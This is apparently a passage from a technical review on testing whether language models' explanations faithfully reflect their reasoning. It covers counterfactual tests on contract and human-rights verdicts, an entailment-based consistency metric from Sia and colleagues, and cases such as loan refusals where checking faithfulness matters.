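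The table shows the contract results. The last column covers only the contracts where the two questions have different correct answers, so the verdict should have changed every time.

| Model | Named the target clause | Verdict changed, all contracts (95% interval) | Verdict changed when it should have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 43.3% (26.7–60.0) | 8 of 12 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 48.3% (31.0–65.5) | 8 of 12 |
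| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 48.0% (28.0–68.0) | 5 of 10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.3% | 50.0% (32.1–67.9) | 7 of 11 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 43.3% (26.7–63.3) | 8 of 12 |
| Legal-Δ-14B | 70.0% | 43.3% (26.7–60.0) | 8 of 12 |

The rates for all contracts look misleadingly low next to the naming rates, because a model that answered every question correctly would have changed its verdict on only 12 of the 30 contracts, or 40%. Qwen3-8B changed its verdict on 13 contracts, eight of those 12 and five of the 18 where it should not have.

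The last column is more informative but very imprecise. Eight out of 12 is 67%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 90%.

The human-rights results are stronger. The models named the target article in 80% to 100% of cases. Sadhu and colleagues also tested five models on a separate sample of cases in which the court had found a violation of exactly one of the two articles. These models changed their verdicts in only 21% to 53% of cases. With about 30 cases per model, the true rate for the model at 53% could be between roughly 34% and 72%, which is still far below 100%.

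Some of the verdict changes had little to do with the law. On the original sample, rewording the question while keeping its meaning changed 14% to 23% of the verdicts. Replacing the control article with a placeholder that had no legal standing changed 10% to 52%. For both Qwen models, the placeholder changed more verdicts than the real article did.

These results support the paper's main conclusion, that naming an authority is poor evidence that the verdict depended on it. The prompt required the models to name one, and they usually did it by restating the question in their opening sentence. Re-engagement varied from 3% to 83% on the contracts, but a model can use a clause without naming it again, so a low figure doesn't mean the model ignored the clause.

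An unchanged verdict does not show whether the model used the clause. When the correct answers differ, giving the same verdict twice means that one of the two is wrong, but the model may have either ignored the clause or misunderstood it. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that swapping the authority changes the question itself. Their experiment with US court decisions avoids this problem by replacing only the name of a cited case with "Doe v. Roe". This changed between 0% and 22% of the answers, but the surrounding text may have been enough to answer correctly without the name.

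A more direct test on contracts would keep the question fixed and edit the relevant clause. The evaluator could take agreements that require notice of compelled disclosure, rewrite the clause to remove that requirement, and check whether the verdict changes. Edits to unrelated clauses would serve as a control. The study tested models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, but only those with up to 14 billion on contracts, so larger commercial models need separate testing.

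### Using entailment inside a counterfactual test

Entailment can help test reasoning faithfulness if the evaluator uses it to check an explanation against the model's predictions. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) do this for an NLI model in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*. They turn the explanation of a prediction into a new hypothesis, work out which label should follow if the explanation is right, and check whether the same model predicts that label.

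In their example, the hypothesis is "The dog is barking at the girl" and the explanation is "The dog is an animal." The new hypothesis is "The animal is barking at the girl." If the model labelled the original as entailed, it should label the new one as entailed too.

A contradiction should turn into an entailment. Suppose a contract has a 60-day notice period and the model rejects "The notice period is 30 days" with the explanation "30 days is not 60 days". Substituting 60 for 30 gives "The notice period is 60 days", which the model should accept. If it still predicts contradiction, the stated reason doesn't account for its behaviour. The metric is:

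score = 1 − distance between the predicted and expected labels

In the simplest version, the distance is 0 if the labels match and 1 if they don't. Other versions use the model's probabilities.

Sia and colleagues tested the metric on hypotheses about photographs. They checked whether it gave higher scores when people agreed with the model's prediction on a rewritten hypothesis than when they disagreed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, one probability-based version scored between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the original label. However, that test left out examples where most people's labels did not match the label the explanation implied. With those examples included, the results were negative.

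The rewriting can also fail. In an example from Sia and colleagues, the hypothesis is that a boy is outdoors, and the explanation is that people usually put tire swings outdoors. Simple substitution replaces the boy with a tire swing. Language models rewrote better than fixed rules did, but an explanation of a contract with several conditions would be much harder to rewrite than a sentence about a dog.

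A more basic limit is that an accurate model will tend to pass whenever the explanation is true, even if the model reached its answer another way. A model could accept "The notice period is 60 days" because the words match the contract, without having compared the two periods. Passing therefore shows only that the explanation is consistent with the model's behaviour on one more input. Failing is more informative if the rewritten hypothesis and its expected label are correct.

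### When support is enough

For many readers, the plain support score measures the right thing. A client who wants to know what a contract requires needs statements that follow from the contract. If the explanation and the clause both give the recipient 30 days, the client can rely on the explanation even if the model's answer was a guess. Sun treats an explanation's usefulness to its reader as separate from its faithfulness, and a supported explanation can be useful because it directs the reader to evidence they can check.

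Barez and colleagues describe a similar example from medicine. A model reaches a correct diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data, then explains the diagnosis with textbook knowledge. The explanation may help a doctor verify the diagnosis, but it could also hide a systematic error and encourage too much trust.

Any explanation that claims to describe a source must also, at a minimum, be supported by that source. The explanation from the model that misread the exception accurately described the model's reasoning, but a client who followed it might destroy records that the law requires them to keep. That explanation would be unacceptable as legal advice whatever its result on a counterfactual test.

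Reasoning faithfulness is needed when the reader wants to know about the decision rather than the document, as with the refused loan. The lender should check every refusal letter for support, since an invented late payment is a serious error. It should also vary the postcode, payment record and length of employment across a sample of applications, and run the unchanged files repeatedly as a control. If changing the postcode alters decisions and the letters never mention it, the lender has evidence of a problem that can exist even when the letters' entailment scores are perfect.
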